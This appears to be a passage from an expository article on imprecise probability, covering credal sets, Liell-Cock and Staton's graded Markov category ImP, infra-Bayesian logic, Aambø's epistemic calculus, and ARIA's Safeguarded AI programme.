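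The theory still assumes that some hypothesis in the class is true. This is easy to satisfy, because the hypothesis that includes every distribution is always true. But that hypothesis guarantees only the reward an action brings in the worst possible case, so the agent needs a true hypothesis that is also informative. If the pairs of bits differ once in a thousand rounds, "the pairs always match" is false and its guarantee no longer holds, so the class should also contain "the pairs match with probability at least 0.99". Choosing such hypotheses takes knowledge of the world, although much less than an exact description would.

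### Why the order of choices matters

Maps that return credal sets don't form a Markov category, because they compose well in sequence but not in parallel. The composite of a map $f$ followed by a map $g$ allows every distribution obtained by taking a distribution that $f$ allows, choosing one from $g(y)$ for each intermediate value $y$, and averaging the choices over the distribution from $f$. The choice for one $y$ doesn't restrict the choice for another.

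Toss a fair coin, and let an unknown party set a bit to heads or tails. If the party sets the bit first, with an unknown probability $q(b)$ for each value $b$, the coin's value $c$ and the bit have the joint distribution $\tfrac12 q(b)$. They match with probability

$$\tfrac12 q(H) + \tfrac12 q(T) = \tfrac12.$$

If the coin comes first, the rule for composition allows a separate distribution $q_c$ for each result of the toss. The joint distribution is $\tfrac12 q_c(b)$, and the probability of a match is

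$$\tfrac12 q_H(H) + \tfrac12 q_T(T),$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1, because the party may copy the coin or contradict it.

In a string diagram, the coin and the bit are two boxes side by side with no wire between them. A Markov category requires that sliding one box above the other leave the result unchanged, but here the two orders give different credal sets, so the diagram has no definite meaning. The operation that turns a set into the credal sets over it is a *monad*, with rules for composing maps of this kind, but it is not *commutative*. Liell-Cock and Staton make this point with a slightly longer example in *Compositional Imprecise Probability* (2025). Their result appears to contradict a lemma that Bart Jacobs published in 2008.

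Requiring the two orders to agree makes things worse. Write $t + u$ for a process that tosses a fair coin to decide between $t$ and $u$, and $t \oplus u$ for one that leaves the decision to the unknown party. It seems reasonable that $t + t = t$ and $t + u = u + t$, and likewise for $\oplus$. If the order of the two kinds of choice doesn't matter either, then

$$t \oplus u = (t \oplus u) + (t \oplus u) = (t \oplus u) + (u \oplus t) = (t + u) \oplus (u + t) = t + u.$$

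An unknown choice would then be the same as a fair coin, so any theory of both kinds of choice has to drop or modify at least one of these equations. Liell-Cock and Staton note that this argument was already known and resembles one by Eckmann and Hilton in topology.

### Naming the unknown choices

Liell-Cock and Staton give each unknown choice a name. A belief is then a function from choices to distributions. More generally, a map from $X$ to $Y$ comes with a finite set $\Gamma$ of possible choices, and is a stochastic matrix $f(y \mid \gamma, x)$ that takes a choice $\gamma$ as an extra input. If $g$ has its own set of choices $\Delta$, the composite depends on both:

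$$(g \circ f)(z \mid \gamma, \delta, x) = \sum_y g(z \mid \delta, y)\, f(y \mid \gamma, x).$$

The set of choices is the map's *grade*, and these maps form a *graded Markov category*, which Liell-Cock and Staton call ImP. It satisfies the usual laws once we keep track of the grades. A belief's credal set consists of the distributions we get by giving the choice $\gamma$ every possible distribution.

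In the coin example, let $a$ be the name of the party's choice. For each value of $a$, the bit equals $a$ and the coin is fair, so the two match with probability one half. Drawing the coin before the bit doesn't change this, because the choice is an input from outside and can't depend on the toss. To describe a party that sees the coin, one has to write this into the model with two names, $a$ for the bit after heads and $a'$ for the bit after tails. There are now four combinations of choices:

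| $a$ (after heads) | $a'$ (after tails) | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1/2 |
| heads | tails | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0 |
| tails | tails | 1/2 |

Mixing the four rows gives every probability from 0 to 1. The model now includes what the party knows, which no longer depends on the order of two lines in a program.

Naming unknown choices also blocks the argument that turned $\oplus$ into a coin toss. That argument swapped the two sides in one copy of $t \oplus u$ but not in the other. Swapping the sides now requires relabelling the choice, and both copies use the same name, so this step is no longer valid.

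One of the two main theorems Liell-Cock and Staton prove about ImP is that composing named maps and then taking the credal set never gives a larger set than taking the credal sets and then composing them. In their example, a fair coin decides whether an unknown bit chooses between red and green or between red and blue. If the same bit is used in both cases, the possible beliefs are the mixtures of "certainly red" and "green or blue with equal probability". Plain credal sets don't record that the bit is the same, so they also allow red after heads with blue after tails, and green after heads with red after tails. Suppose a bet pays $1 for red, $2 for green and nothing for blue. With one name for the bit, the bet's expected value is exactly $1 whatever the bit is. With plain credal sets, its worst-case expected value is only 50 cents, when red follows heads and blue follows tails.

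In the other theorem, Liell-Cock and Staton prove that ImP keeps no more detail than it needs. Treating any two different maps in ImP as equal would either equate beliefs with different credal sets or break the rules for composition and for branching programs. For example, an unknown bit and its opposite must remain different maps even though they have the same credal set.

### What the names cost

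An agent that uses ImP has to carry a list of names with every belief. The list grows as the agent combines beliefs, at a rate that depends on what the unknown party can see. For example, a bit that may depend on ten earlier coin tosses needs a separate name for each of the $2^{10} = 1024$ possible results. Plain credal sets need no such list, because their composition rule already allows a new choice after every intermediate result. They therefore suit infra-Bayesianism, where nature can react to the whole history. The failure of commutativity is harmless there, since the order of events is part of the problem. Names are worth the extra bookkeeping when the agent knows that some unknown quantity was fixed in advance or affects several parts of the world at once.

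ImP also covers fewer credal sets, because it allows only finite sets of outcomes and its credal sets have finitely many corners. This excludes sets with curved edges, such as those Appel and Kosoy use to extend their forecaster to infinitely many hypotheses. Liell-Cock and Staton leave programs with an unbounded number of unknown choices to future work. Each name stands for a single draw from a fresh urn, so the agent can't draw repeatedly from one urn to learn what is in it.

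They also leave open how to do statistical inference in such a language. One can condition separately for each choice, because stochastic matrices have conditionals. But if the probability of the observation also depends on the choice, rebuilding the joint belief from its marginal and conditional requires using the same choice in both. Composition in ImP always treats the choices of its two parts as separate, and nothing in the category can merge them afterwards.

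Conditioning is awkward for credal sets even without names. Suppose the unknown party sets the bit, someone tosses the coin, and the agent learns only whether the bit and the coin match. Beforehand, a ticket that pays $100 if the coin shows heads is worth $50. If the agent learns that they match, the coin shows heads exactly when the bit does, which could have any probability from 0 to 1. If it learns that they differ, heads on the coin means tails on the bit, which is just as uncertain. Either way, the ticket's worst-case value drops to zero, and the agent will sell it for a dollar, although a plan to keep it in both cases was worth $50. Statisticians call this *dilation*. An agent can avoid such reversals by following its original plan, but then its response to evidence depends on both what it wants and what it believes.

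### A logic for incomplete hypotheses

Solomonoff's mixture gives simpler programs more weight. Doing the same for hypotheses made of credal sets requires a language in which to measure their length. *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, which came out of the AI safety training programme SERI MATS, is an attempt to develop such a language from an idea of Kosoy's. The language's formulas describe decision problems with hidden states. A predicate on a space is, roughly, a credal set that may also contain measures with total weight below one. "And" is the intersection of two such sets, and "or" is the smallest closed convex set that contains both.

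This logic lacks some familiar laws, including the distribution of "and" over "or". Plain credal sets must be convex, so "the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails" allows every bias. Combining this with "the coin is fair" leaves the fair coin. But "certain heads and fair" and "certain tails and fair" are both impossible, so the distributed version is impossible too.

The more serious problem is to find a category in which the formulas have a meaning. The natural candidate, compact Polish spaces with continuous maps, fails because "and" is not continuous. For example, the beliefs "the state is exactly $1/n$" and "the state is exactly 0" contradict each other for every $n$, but as $n$ grows the first approaches the second, and in the limit they agree. The project tried several other categories and found none that works for the full logic, in which one can also form predicates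 about predicates. It is unclear whether the obstacles are technical or more fundamental. A restricted version for finite sets works and covers all the project's examples.

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* also describes a way to construct hypotheses without the logic. It starts with a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle, and places no constraints on the oracle's answers. Each possible oracle gives one environment, and the closed convex hull of all these environments is a hypothesis, whose weight can depend on the length of the program. Unlike a reflective oracle, which has to give correct answers about other machines, this oracle represents the unknown party.

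Conditioning is also a problem for the logic. Every map from one space to predicates on another gives a predicate on pairs. But we can't require every predicate on pairs to come from such a map, because a joint belief in infra-Bayesianism doesn't always split into a marginal and a conditional. In general, an infra-Bayesian update also depends on the agent's loss function, as the ticket example suggests it should.

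### Combining values instead of distributions

Aambø (2026), in *A categorical formalization of epistemic uncertainty frameworks*, uses category theory in a different way. An *epistemic calculus* is an ordered collection of belief values with a rule for fusing two of them. The rule must be associative and symmetric, must respect the order, and must have a neutral value that stands for complete ignorance. One example uses intervals of probabilities, with intersection as the rule and the whole interval from 0 to 1 as the neutral value. Fusing $[0.2, 0.6]$ with $[0.5, 0.9]$ gives $[0.5, 0.6]$. (Two intervals that don't overlap have no fusion, which the definition overlooks.)

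This setting makes it possible to prove that some attitudes to evidence conflict. Aambø shows that a calculus with least upper bounds can't have all three of the following properties, except in trivial cases:

- for any two values $y$ and $z$, there is a greatest value that one can fuse with $y$ without exceeding $z$;
- fusing a belief with further evidence never lowers it;
- fusing two beliefs with the same evidence never changes which is stronger.

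Roughly speaking, the first and third properties force the calculus to contain evidence against a claim, and the second rules such evidence out.

Bayes' rule is not symmetric, so Aambø treats it as an operation on top of a calculus. Its values are positive numbers that represent odds, and fusion is multiplication. In the medical test from the first section, the prior odds of sick to healthy are 1 to 99, and a positive result is 18 times as likely for a sick person as for a healthy one. Aambø's formula returns 5.5, which is the correct posterior odds of healthy to sick, the inverse of sick to healthy.

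An epistemic calculus does not replace a Markov category. It combines values for one claim at a time and has no joint states, so it can't express the difference between a bit fixed before a toss and one fixed after it. Aambø mentions Markov categories only as another theory of Bayesian updating.

### The Oxford project and its funder

One funder, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), helped bring together research on credal sets and research on Markov categories. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to build software for specifying precisely what an AI should design and for verifying that the design meets the specification. Liell-Cock and Staton write that ARIA's workshops in 2023 and 2024 emphasised imprecise probability, and they thank Appel, Kosoy and Di Lavore, among others, for discussions there. Both their paper and Appel and Kosoy's acknowledge ARIA's support.

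The University of Oxford's *Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI* was one of the projects in the programme, and ran from October 2024 to September 2026. For its first year it set itself three aims:

- imprecise probability, to give bounds on the probability of unsafe behaviour;
- models of random systems that change over time;
- a method of version control for both that keeps track of what the models mean.

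Liell-Cock, Di Lavore and Román were all members of the project. Its page lists no publications. *Compositional Imprecise Probability* addresses the first aim but does not bound the behaviour of any actual system. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), another team in the programme planned to connect its work on quasi-Borel spaces with other formalisms, including one for imprecise probability.

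The programme changed course while the Oxford project was running. The mathematician John Baez described the change on his blog, Azimuth, in *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (November 2025). Originally, many teams were designing formalisms, and David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to integrate them all, a job Baez calls huge. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, then separated all but a few of the teams from the main project and let the separated teams work on what they liked. The main project kept three parts, which were software for programming with concepts from category theory, Myers's general framework for building systems out of smaller ones, and example applications. Baez thought that Owen Lynch, also a member of the Oxford project, would help build the software.

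None of the three parts Baez lists is about imprecise probability. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page marks Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety as closed and Myers's as active, though "closed" may mean only that a grant reached its planned end. Myers and several colleagues were due to write a 300-page account of the whole framework by September 2026, the month the Oxford project ended.
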